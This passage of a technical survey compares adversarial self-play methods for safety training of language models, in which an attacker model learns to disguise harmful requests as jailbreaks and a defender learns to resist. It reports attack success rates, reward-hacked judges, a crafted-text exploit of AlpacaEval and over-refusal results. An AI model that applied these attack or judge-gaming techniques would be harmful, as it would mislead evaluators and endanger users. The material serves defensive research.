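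They write that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they give no failure rates with and without the grade. The seven grading criteria cover clarity, completeness and likely user satisfaction, but none covers whether the answer is true. In one of their sample exchanges, about a home-made submarine, the answer gives the pressure at a depth of 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times.

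The measured gains are modest. Win rates are against the original model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge. Ties are counted separately, so an unchanged model would win about a third of the time. Self-play won 40.6% of comparisons with the quality grade and 40.1% without it, while ordinary GRPO on Alpaca, an existing dataset of instructions, won 40.9%. Further self-play starting from the GRPO model raised the win rate to 43.1% with the grade and lowered it to 40.0% without it. With the grade, the largest gain was on a set of conversational questions, while results on one set of chatbot-style requests got worse.

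The reward model may have mattered as much as the grade. With the reward model that had led to the Python answers, rewards rose during training but AlpacaEval scores did not, whichever algorithm was used. The final experiments used a newer reward model.

### Win rates and exploitability

None of these studies measures exploitability. The duality gap appears in the theory behind S-SPPO but not in its experiments.

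| Study | Training signal | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO and S-SPPO | Preference loss | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo; Arena-Hard; MT-Bench |
| DNO, 2026 study | Preference loss | Win rates against GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 |
| Prompt difficulty | Preference loss; scalar rewards choose the pairs | AlpacaEval; Arena-Hard |
| *Survive or Collapse* | Scalar-reward reinforcement learning | Accuracy on fixed test sets |
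| Language Self-Play | Scalar-reward reinforcement learning | Win rate against the original model |

Comparisons with a fixed opponent put a positive lower bound on a model's exploitability only when the opponent wins more than half of them. GPT-4o won 81.5% of the raw comparisons with the DNO-trained Mistral model. If GPT-4o counts as a permitted opponent and its verdicts set the payoffs, that model's exploitability is at least 31.5 percentage points. For the DNO-trained Llama model, the same calculation gives 1.7 points, which is within sampling error of zero. S-SPPO's Llama model won 52.2% of its raw comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, which gives no such bound, and some other opponent might still beat the model easily.

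A better test would be to freeze the final model, train a fresh copy to beat it using the original training tools and judge, and report how often the copy wins. This would still give only a lower bound on exploitability, but it could reveal weaknesses that testing against a single fixed opponent may miss.

Such a search might find a weakness in the judge before it found one in the model. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which a program that answered every prompt with the same specially crafted text achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. If a judge has this weakness, a policy can reach low exploitability by producing such text itself.

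## Zero-sum training of an attacker and a defender

In Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum method of Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. The model learns from scalar rewards through reinforcement learning, without paired comparisons. Paulus and colleagues use Self-RedTeam as a baseline for AdvGame, their preference-based method.

### One update of Self-RedTeam

The training prompts come from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Half of the 26,000 prompts are harmful requests, and half are harmless requests with a similar form. Half of each group goes straight to the defender. The rest are seeds for the attacker, and an update that starts from a seed has five steps:

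1. The attacker rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should keep its aim but become harder to recognise, and a harmless seed should look suspicious but stay harmless.
2. The defender reads the rewritten prompt and answers it.
3. Both roles write out their reasoning first. This reasoning stays hidden from the opponent and from the judge.
4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
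5. These three labels set both roles' rewards, and one update changes the shared weights.

The table shows the defender's reward for each outcome. The weight h applies to harmfulness and the weight f to refusing when appropriate. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

| Prompt | Defender refuses | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
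| Harmless | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

Refusing everything therefore lowers the defender's reward by 2f on every harmless prompt. The full game is only approximately zero-sum, because two further rewards are not offset in the opponent's payoff. Both roles earn a bonus for separating their reasoning from their answer, and the attacker earns another if the rewritten prompt has the same harmfulness label as its seed.

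The algorithm then gives every token an advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that token's probability:

A_t = R − 0.01 · [sum over i ≥ t of log(π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i))]

R is the total reward, and y_i is the i-th token, conditioned on the tokens before it. The second term is the KL penalty on the rest of the output. The algorithm normalizes advantages separately for each role by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

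To see why the separation matters, suppose three of four attacks fail and one succeeds, with a reward of 1.5 for a win and −1.5 for a loss. If the algorithm pooled both roles, every win would get an advantage of 1 and every loss −1. Most of the attacker's signal would then only discourage the attacks it had just written. Within the attacker role, the successful attack gets 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the update concentrates on the attack that worked. The defender's update concentrates on its one failure. Liu and colleagues call separating the roles critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

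Training on game rewards alone makes the model worse at ordinary conversation, so the full method adds supervised training on 30,000 examples, most of them built from harmless requests. The original model answers each request and then writes reasoning that could have led to its answer. A run of 200 updates takes two to four hours on four high-end GPUs.

### Separate weights in GPO and MAGIC

An earlier method used two models. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained separate attacking and defending copies of Llama 2 7B, a method they call GPO. The objective is

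max over π, min over μ of: average of [r(x, y) − D(x)]

where the attacker μ writes prompt x, the defender π gives answer y, r is a safety score and D rewards prompts that differ from earlier ones. Training alternates between 200 steps for the defender and 400 for the attacker. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average policies approach an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, assuming exact updates from a uniform starting policy. The practical algorithm keeps the last policies instead, and the proof says nothing about those.

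*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate weights. Wen and colleagues argue that opposite objectives pull a shared model's weights in conflicting directions. One result from Self-RedTeam fits this argument. With Llama-3.1-8B, its attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks. The rate was about 0.1% or less for three Qwen models, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's existing caution. Wen and colleagues don't test a shared-weight version of MAGIC, so the effect of sharing weights remains unknown.

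MAGIC first teaches the attacker to rewrite prompts from supervised examples, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses the task. Reinforcement learning then alternates between the players. The defender trains for 15 steps against a frozen attacker, giving four answers to each prompt, and GRPO reinforces the better ones. The attacker then trains for 15 steps against a frozen defender, so each player only approximates a best response to the other.

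The rewards resemble Self-RedTeam's, with h = 1 and f = 0.5, but the judge is a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard. The refusal reward also depends on the original seed's label instead of the rewritten prompt's, and there is no bonus for keeping the seed's intent. The attacker can therefore gain by turning a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, which its instructions forbid. When the defender rightly answers such a prompt, it earns 0.5 instead of 1.5.

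### What Self-RedTeam's theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a safety theorem for a simplified reward that scores a harmful answer −1, a safe answer at least 0 and a refusal 0. Let V be the defender's average payoff at equilibrium and s(x) the defender's average score on prompt x.

1. A defender that always refused would earn 0. The equilibrium defender can't gain by switching to that policy, so V ≥ 0.
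2. An attacker that always sent prompt x would bring the defender's payoff to s(x). The equilibrium attacker can't gain by switching to that policy, so s(x) ≥ V.
3. Therefore s(x) ≥ 0 for every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

Training stops short of an exact equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, the first step gives V ≥ −ε and the second gives s(x) ≥ V − ε. So s(x) ≥ −2ε, and the bound weakens gradually as ε grows.

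The theorem constrains only the defender's average score, so it allows some harmful answers. A defender that gives harmful answers 10% of the time, at −1, and helpful answers 90% of the time, at +0.5, averages 0.35 and satisfies the theorem. At an exact equilibrium, this can happen only on prompts the attacker never sends, because on any other prompt the defender would score higher by replacing its harmful answers with refusals. But those are the prompts that matter when the defender faces a new attacker.

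Without its two bonuses, the reward that Self-RedTeam actually uses gives a stronger result. A perfect defender earns h + f on every prompt by refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. The same three steps then give s(x) ≥ h + f, which is also the maximum, so an exact equilibrium defender never gives an answer that the judge labels harmful. Near equilibrium, s(x) ≥ h + f − 2ε. A harmful answer to a harmful prompt scores 2(h + f) below the maximum, so its probability is at most ε/(h + f). With MAGIC's weights and ε = 0.05, this bound is 3.3%.

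Both versions assume that the attacker can send any prompt. In training, it rewrites a random seed from a set of about 13,000 and should stay close to that seed. Suppose a certain rewrite of one seed would turn a prompt that is always refused into one that always gets a harmful answer. With MAGIC's weights, finding that rewrite would raise the attacker's average payoff by only 3/13,000, or about 0.0002. Training can therefore miss such an attack and still end very close to equilibrium. A network may transfer what it learns from similar seeds, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

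Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one. They treat the two bonuses as soft constraints on the players and cite the defender's harmlessness rate, which approaches 100% during training, as evidence that the constraints are strong enough. But that rate measures success only against the current attacker, which may have become weaker. Training also differs from the theory because the two roles share weights, so neither can change its policy alone.

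### A guarantee for every answer

MAGIC's theorem uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter solution concept than Nash equilibrium. It requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends, whereas a Nash equilibrium only requires an optimal response to the attacker's actual mix of prompts. Wen and colleagues prove that if every prompt has a safe fallback answer scoring at least 0, then every answer such a defender gives with positive probability also scores at least 0.

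To prove this, let M be the highest score any answer to a fixed prompt can earn. The fallback ensures that M is at least 0. If the defender gave any probability to an answer scoring below M, it could raise its average score by moving that probability to a top-scoring answer. An optimal defender therefore gives only top-scoring answers. This rules out the 10% of harmful answers in the earlier example.

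The argument does not involve the attacker's policy. Any defender that responds optimally to every prompt has the same guarantee, whether or not it was trained in a game, so the theorem gives no reason to train the attacker. In practice, the attacker is meant to find prompts on which the defender is still far from optimal, and how well it does this can only be determined by experiment.

The guarantee no longer holds exactly when a KL penalty is added. The best penalised policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so any answer that the reference policy can give keeps some probability. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt harmfully 30% of the time and refuses otherwise, and that harmful answers score −1 and refusals score 0. The optimal defender is still harmful 5.5% of the time at β = 0.5, but only about 0.002% of the time at β = 0.1, so the guarantee nearly holds when the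 penalty is small. Wen and colleagues include a KL term in their written objective but set it to zero in the reported run. Even without the penalty, a network gives every text some probability under ordinary sampling, so the theorem describes a limit that training can only approach.

If harmful answers score −1 and the defender comes within ε of the best score on a particular prompt, it gives a harmful answer to that prompt with probability at most ε/(1 + M). This bound is useful, but it requires near-optimal behaviour on that prompt, whereas training optimises an average over the prompts the attacker happens to send.

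### Self-play compared with fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of that Llama model modified to rarely refuse. Their main baseline is a defender trained by the same algorithm on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives attack success rates for the two conditions, both of which used supervised data. HarmBench here is a collection of precomputed attacks from 15 methods, the WildJailbreak test uses disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains attack prompts that people shared online.

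| Model | HarmBench, fixed prompts | HarmBench, self-play | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.3% | 17.8% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 16.1% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.4% | 6.4% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7% | 14.4% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
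| Llama-3.1-8B, rarely refuses | 26.0% | 22.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

Both kinds of training helped a great deal. The original Qwen2.5-14B had rates of 13.1%, 74.2% and 21.7% on the three tests. Self-play's advantage over training on fixed prompts is less general. Self-play did better on all five models only on WildJailbreak, whose plain requests also supply the training seeds. On HarmBench it was better for three models and slightly worse for two. On DAN it was slightly worse for four, though all four differences were under one percentage point.

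The fixed-prompt defender was apparently trained only on the plain requests, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of disguised prompts from the benefit of an attacker that keeps learning. Training against a frozen attacker would separate them, and MAGIC's ablations include one.

Adding supervised data left the model more vulnerable to attack than self-play alone. Without the data, self-play on Qwen2.5-14B reduced attack success to 27.2% on WildJailbreak and 4.0% on DAN, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the data raised the win rate to 38.1%, but attack success also rose, to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and 10.6% on DAN. The data only partly restored precise instruction-following. On IFEval, the model followed every instruction in 80.4% of prompts before training, 69.1% after self-play alone and 74.3% after self-play with the data.

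#### Adaptive attacks and other judges

After training, the three Qwen models resisted adaptive attacks better in all nine tests. PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51% in relative terms, for example from 21.8% to 10.8% on the 14-billion-parameter model. On the same model, the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated search for readable attack prompts, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests, compared with 76% to 88% before training. That test had only 50 requests, so the smallest improvement, from 88% to 80%, is a difference of four requests.

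These results are good evidence that the training transfers to unfamiliar attackers, because none of the three methods was used in training and other models judged the answers. But they compare each defender only with its original model, so they can't show that self-play transfers better than training on fixed prompts.

WildGuard supplied the training labels and also scored several of the fixed tests, so the defender might have learned WildGuard's particular mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked this by training Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard and scoring it with WildGuard, and most safety scores improved slightly. Wen and colleagues did the reverse, scoring the published Self-RedTeam version of the same model with Qwen3Guard. Attack success was again lower than for the original model on HarmBench (23.7% against 36.3%) and WildJailbreak (44.2% against 70.1%). It hardly changed on DAN (32.3% against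 32.7%), although Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Most of the improvement therefore holds under a different judge, but the DAN result may not.

Circuit breakers, a 2024 technique that does not use a game, were also competitive with Self-RedTeam on one model. The technique trains a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led to a lower rate of harmful output than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench (10.5% against 13.8%) and DAN (5.0% against 21.3%), and the model answered almost as many harmless XSTest prompts. Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak, and circuit breakers had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

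### Hidden reasoning and over-refusal

On Llama-3.1-8B, self-play without hidden reasoning produced the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak, 2.4%. But the model also learned to refuse many harmless prompts written to look like attacks, answering only 52.8% of them, down from 98.4% before training.

Hidden reasoning alone raised that share to 85.2%, and adding supervised data raised it to 93.6%, though Liu and colleagues credit hidden reasoning with the full rise to 93.6%. On the Llama version that rarely refuses, hidden reasoning raised the share from 47.0% to 91.8%, but adding supervised data lowered it to 80.6%. The share for Qwen2.5-14B stayed between 94.8% and 96.9% under all three conditions, so there was little need for either method.

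The conclusion depends on which over-refusal test is used. The Llama model without hidden reasoning answered 98.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, more than the original model did. But XSTest uses plain questions that contain alarming words, and this model's over-refusal problem appeared only with harmless prompts written in the style of an attack.

In MAGIC, only the attacker uses hidden reasoning. When Wen and colleagues also required it of a Qwen2.5-7B defender, the defender answered 65% of XSTest prompts in one of their tables and 70% in another, down from 94% for the original model. Hidden reasoning therefore doesn't always reduce over-refusal. The drop may be because MAGIC gives the defender no supervised examples of such reasoning.

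### When attacks become uniform

An attacker trained only to win tends to repeat itself. The defender sees each prompt before answering, so the attacker, like the leader in Stackelberg learning, gains nothing by being unpredictable. If one prompt produces the lowest score, the attacker's best policy is to send it every time. Zheng and colleagues point out that, without a reward for variety, their attacker's equilibrium policy does this. A defender trained against it sees very little of what other attackers might try.

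Their theoretical remedy subtracts γ times the attacker's entropy from the objective. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Because the attacker minimises the objective, this term rewards variety, but their printed update formula reverses the term's sign and would reward repetition. Their experiments use a different diversity reward, which compares each prompt's wording and meaning with those of earlier prompts.

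In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the diversity reward reduced attack success more than the game itself did. On a set of red-teaming prompts from Anthropic, attack success was 10.9% for a defender trained by ordinary RLHF for the same number of steps, 9.3% for GPO without the diversity reward and 4.5% for GPO with it. Two other sets of harmful prompts gave the same pattern, as did a set of unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, where the rates were 16.7%, 15.4% and 10.4%. They didn't train a defender on varied prompts from an attacker that had stopped learning, so variety alone might account for most of the gain.

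Self-RedTeam has no diversity reward. Liu and colleagues argue that the changing defender encourages varied attacks as such a reward would, because an attack stops earning reward once the defender has learned to handle it. They compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 published categories. The largest category held 86% of the attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed defender and 30% of those from the self-play attacker. The effective number of categories, meaning the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play.

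Training against the fixed opponent also made the attacker rewrite prompts less faithfully. By the end, only about 60% of its prompts kept the seed's harmfulness label, so part of its success came from changing the task.

Self-play seems to preserve variety more than create it. The self-play attacker scored only about 4% higher than the untrained attacker on a measure of difference in meaning. Liu and colleagues also report that the self-play attacks had higher perplexity under the base model (24.7 against 8.6), which means the model gave them lower probability. The main text gives the lower figure for the attacker with a fixed opponent, but the appendix gives it for the untrained attacker. Higher perplexity does not necessarily make an attack more effective.

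Training against a learning defender doesn't always stop an attacker from narrowing its range of attacks. In MAGIC, an attacker that started without supervised rewriting examples gradually concentrated on a few kinds of attack, even though the defender was also learning. An attacker first trained on a varied set of examples developed a broader mix. The variety of attacks may therefore depend as much on the attacker's initial training as on whether the defender changes.

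It is also uncertain whether more varied attacks produce a more robust defender. Self-play without hidden reasoning had the least varied attacks of any version Liu and colleagues tested. Yet on Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded less often against its defender than against the defender trained with hidden reasoning. The defender trained without hidden reasoning also refused more of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

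### MAGIC's results and ablations

With Qwen3Guard as the judge, MAGIC reduced attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 36.3% to 5.5% on HarmBench, from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN. The model answered almost the same share of harmless prompts as before. On Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak attack success fell from 58.3% to 7.6%, but the share of plain harmless prompts the model answered also fell, from 93.6% to 88.8%, and its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 38.1% to 31.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, two tables give different WildJailbreak attack success rates for what appears to be the same defender, 14.7% and 28.1%, though both are well below the original 65.9%.

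These scores are much better than Self-RedTeam's, but MAGIC differs in more than its separate weights. Its judge, reinforcement-learning algorithm and supervised training of the attacker are also different, and it uses no supervised data for the defender. In addition, the judge used in the fixed tests was the one that supplied the rewards when MAGIC trained the Qwen models.

The ablations, all on Qwen2.5-7B, show more clearly what the learning attacker adds. Columns two and three give attack success, and columns four and five give the share of harmless prompts answered.

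| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless, looks like an attack | Harmless, plain | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker | 2.9% | 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 3.5% | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker, no supervised start | 7.3% | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 5.5% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

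The attack success rate on WildJailbreak for training without an attacker is 12.7% in Wen and colleagues' summary table but 2.4% in their full results. Whichever figure is correct, full MAGIC has the highest attack success rate of the four trained versions on this test. However, it answers many more harmless prompts than the other two versions trained with an attacker, and twice as many harmless prompts that look like attacks as the version trained without one. The pattern is stronger on Llama-3.1-8B. There, the defender trained against a frozen attacker had an attack success rate of 2.8% on WildJailbreak but answered only 68% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks. With full MAGIC, the figures were 28.1% and 95.6%.

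Training against a learning attacker mainly taught the defender when not to refuse, whereas the usual argument for letting the attacker keep learning predicts a defender that resists more attacks. Wen and colleagues explain that a capable attacker also writes convincing harmless prompts, so a defender that refuses everything does badly. Since refusing more often is enough to lower attack success, we can't tell from the table which defender is better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

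The results for Qwen2.5-7B are worse under adaptive attacks on HarmBench requests than on the fixed tests. GPT-4o judged the answers to these attacks. AutoDAN-turbo, one of the attacks, stores what worked in earlier attempts and retrieves it for later ones.

| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
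| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Both defenders improved against every attack, and MAGIC improved more. But the strongest attack still succeeded against MAGIC on more than half of the requests, even though the attacks were fairly light, with three rounds of refinement for PAIR and TAP and 50 steps for GCG. X-Teaming succeeded on 85% of requests against MAGIC, compared with 95% against the original model. Wen and colleagues ran none of these attacks on the frozen-attacker version, so it remains unknown whether training against a learning attacker improves resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

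They also tested the trained attacker on its own. It rewrote each of 600 harmful requests once, without adjusting to the target. It succeeded 58% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37% for an untrained attacker. Its success rate was also higher than the untrained attacker's by 11 percentage points against Llama-3.1-8B, 17 against a Mistral model and 7 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the improvement transferred to models it had never faced. Some of the improvement may come from the supervised examples, since the comparison omits an attacker trained on them alone. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. The defender had removed the whole advantage of the attacker it trained with, which is a narrower result than resisting AutoDAN-turbo.

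## Separate attacker and defender trained on paired comparisons

In AdvGame, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Paulus and colleagues give the attacker and the defender separate weights because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also replace Self-RedTeam's scalar rewards with paired comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two attacks or two answers.

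### One training step

The seeds are plain requests from WildJailbreak, each with a label of harmful or harmless. Each step processes a batch of seeds. For one seed, it works as follows:

1. The attacker reads the seed and its label and writes two prompts.
2. A faithfulness judge checks whether each prompt keeps the seed's intent.
3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful prompt. It sees only the prompt, not the seed or the label.
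4. A judge picks the better answer to each prompt.
5. A judge compares the two winning answers from the attacker's point of view, which decides which prompt wins.

Both models then take a gradient step at the same time. A seed yields up to two pairs of answers for the defender and one pair of prompts for the attacker. If only one prompt is faithful, it wins automatically. If neither is, the algorithm skips the seed.

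Using the winning answers in step 5 makes the attacker play against a slightly better defender than the current one. If a prompt draws a harmful answer half the time, both answers are harmful only a quarter of the time, so the attacker does better with prompts that succeed reliably. In an ablation, using the winning answers slightly improved the final defender.

In the Qwen runs, both players start from Qwen2.5-7B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is the judge. Llama-3.1-8B refuses to write attacks, so the attacker in the Llama runs is an "abliterated" copy, edited to stop refusing. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, which is at most 768 GPU-hours. The Self-RedTeam run described earlier used 8 to 16 GPU-hours, so some of AdvGame's advantage may come from more computation.

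### What the judges compare

The defender's judge picks the more helpful answer to a harmless seed and the better deflection of a harmful one. Deflecting means giving safe information on a related subject. The judge rates both answers from 0 to 10 in a single query. For deflection, an unreadable, irrelevant or fully compliant answer scores 0 to 2, a bare refusal 3 to 5 and a constructive redirection 8 to 10. In the judge's instructions, an answer to a question about making explosives scores 9 if it declines and then explains in general terms how mining and construction use explosives.

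The judge sees the seed and the answers but not the attacker's prompts, so an attacker can't raise its score by writing text aimed at the judge. Hiding the prompts also creates a loophole that the faithfulness check has to close. An attacker could replace a harmless question about cooking with one about gardening. The defender would answer the gardening question properly, but the judge would compare that answer with the cooking question and treat it as a deflection, so the attacker would win.

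### Why the attacker's goal is swapped

An attacker whose objective is the negative of the defender's would gain by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame avoids this by swapping the judge's two criteria, helpfulness and deflection, for the attacker. The attacker wins on a harmful seed by getting a compliant answer, and on a harmless seed by getting a deflection. It is therefore trained to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

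The table illustrates the difference for a harmful seed, with made-up scores.

| Defender's answer | Defender's score | Attacker's score if negated | Attacker's score if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Detailed harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the negated goal, gibberish scores as high for the attacker as a real jailbreak and is probably easier to cause, but with the swapped goal it scores nothing. Under the swapped goal, the two players' scores in this example add up to 9 for readable answers and 0 for gibberish, so the game is close to zero-sum except on answers that are bad by both criteria.

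The objection applies to negating these particular judges. It applies less to Self-RedTeam, although that method also uses a negated reward. If Self-RedTeam's classifier labels gibberish as a harmless answer, the attacker earns 2h less for gibberish than for a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. On a harmless prompt, gibberish would earn the defender the maximum reward. Self-RedTeam's attacker therefore has little reason to cause gibberish, but the game reward does little to stop the defender from producing it.

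Paulus and colleagues base their argument for the swap on the structure of the rewards. The ablations below all keep the swapped goal, so they don't measure its effect.

### Two DPO losses and an IPO version

The defender minimises the ordinary DPO loss over pairs of answers to the same prompt x. The attacker μ minimises the same loss over the two prompts, x_w and x_l, that it wrote for a seed s with label c:

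−log σ(β log[μ(x_w|c,s)/μ_ref(x_w|c,s)] − β log[μ(x_l|c,s)/μ_ref(x_l|c,s)])

No gradient passes between the attacker and the defender. Each model's loss takes the other's text as fixed data, and the opponent affects that loss only through the pairs it helps create.

The attacker's penalty keeps its prompts readable. Paulus and colleagues want the attacker to explore as widely as possible, but searching all possible strings is infeasible, so they restrict it to ordinary language. They leave unreadable attacks such as GCG to a separate filter that rejects improbable text.

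The second version, AdvGame-IPO-MD, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. The defender instead plays a preference game against another defender that answers the same prompt, and likewise for the attacker. The loss is a squared error from the IPO family, but the printed formula multiplies the log-ratio gap h by β before subtracting 1/(2β), whereas the standard IPO loss in the same paper uses h alone. At β = 0.1, the extra β raises the target for h from 5 to 50, which is equivalent to making the penalty ten times weaker. The extra β may be a misprint.

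### The moving-average generator

In the main versions, a moving average of each model generates the training samples, rather than the model with the newest weights. Each step updates this average by the rule that Nash Prox uses for its anchor, with a share γ for the newest weights. The algorithm also returns these averages at the end. Paulus and colleagues give a "decay rate" of γ = 0.95, which probably follows the usual convention that each step keeps 95% of the old average, so that it reflects roughly the last 20 steps. Taken literally, the rule would instead put 95% of the weight on the newest model and smooth very little.

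They introduce the average as an approximation to Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies, but it resembles that mixture only at first. If the average retains 95% of its previous value at each step, the reference model's share falls to 0.6% after 100 steps, while Nash-MD's mixture pulls towards the reference policy at every step. Nash-MD's convergence proof therefore does not cover this procedure.

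### An equilibrium for a better-informed defender

Paulus and colleagues state that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Their argument has two steps:

1. For a given seed, label and prompt, the defender's penalised objective is strictly concave in its probabilities. It has a single optimum, π*(y|c,s,x), whatever the attacker does.
2. Against π*, the attacker's penalised objective is also strictly concave, so the attacker has a single optimum too.

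The difficulty is in the first step, because the optimum π* depends on the seed and its label, but the defender receives only the prompt. An appendix to the paper acknowledges this for the IPO version, noting that optimal behaviour requires knowing the original seed. The proof therefore applies to a game in which the defender also sees the seed and its label.

Without that information, the best policy averages the reward over the seeds that could have produced the prompt:

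π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(average of R(c,s,x,y) given x / β) / Z

The average depends on how often the attacker turns each seed into x, so the defender's optimum depends on the attacker after all.

A small game, which is not from the paper, shows the size of the effect. In it, an ambiguous prompt can come from a harmful or a harmless seed. The defender either complies or deflects, earning 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The penalty is β = 0.1, and the reference model complies half the time.

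| Share of these prompts that come from harmful seeds | Defender's best compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 80% | 0.2% |

A defender given each request's label would comply with 99.995% of the harmless requests and 0.005% of the harmful ones, but no policy given only the prompt can achieve both rates.

Now suppose that 60% of seeds are harmful and that the attacker can turn any seed into either the ambiguous prompt or a clear one that the defender always handles correctly. The attacker receives a reward of 1 when the defender makes the wrong choice, and incurs the same penalty for departing from a reference attacker that uses the two prompts equally often. At equilibrium, the attacker uses the ambiguous prompt for 88% of harmful seeds and nearly all harmless ones, and the defender complies with it 20% of the time. The defender therefore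 gives harmful answers to 20% of the harmful requests sent this way and refuses 80% of the harmless ones.

This toy game still has only one equilibrium. A defender that complies more often attracts more harmful seeds, which lowers its best compliance rate, so the two can balance at only one point. The equilibrium may also be unique in more general games, but the published argument doesn't prove it.

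Even here, the players approach the equilibrium slowly. If the attacker starts by always sending the ambiguous prompt and the players then take turns best-responding to each other, the defender's compliance rate starts at 12%, then moves to 33%, 14%, 29% and 15%. Averaging over recent policies would dampen these swings, which may be one reason the moving average helps in practice.

The reward design determines whether the problem arises. Self-RedTeam's classifier labels the rewritten prompt, which the defender can see. MAGIC bases its refusal reward on the seed's label, so it has the same ambiguity as AdvGame.

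### How much the learning attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues removed one component at a time from the DPO version on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Point-wise judge | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
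| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacker had learned to produce the correct output format but not to write more successful attacks. A defender trained against it still achieved 99% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. With the attacker fixed, the method is online DPO on prompts rewritten by a language model rather than a game between two learners.

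The components that keep training stable matter more. With a judge that scores each answer separately, the defender achieved 60% to 65% of the improvement. Without the moving average, it achieved 33% to 43%. These shares can't be added together, because the components may depend on one another. Removing the average may have changed both which weights generated the samples and which weights the team tested.

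Paulus and colleagues list a learning attacker among the critical parts of the method. On these tests it is the least important of the three, though it halves attack success on WildJailbreak. In MAGIC's ablation, the defender trained against a frozen attacker did better on WildJailbreak, but it also refused more harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues report that using a fixed attacker left general ability unchanged. All the figures in the table come from fixed lists of prompts, where a learning attacker's contribution may be hardest to see.

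A judge with 7 billion parameters produced higher training rewards than one with 32 billion. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as a sign of reward hacking, since a weaker judge is easier to exploit.

### Results on fixed prompts

Columns two to four show attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o. Columns five and six show the share of harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and XSTest, respectively, that were answered. AdvGame-GRPO uses the same game with scalar rewards.

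| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless, looks like an attack | Harmless, plain | Arena-Hard |
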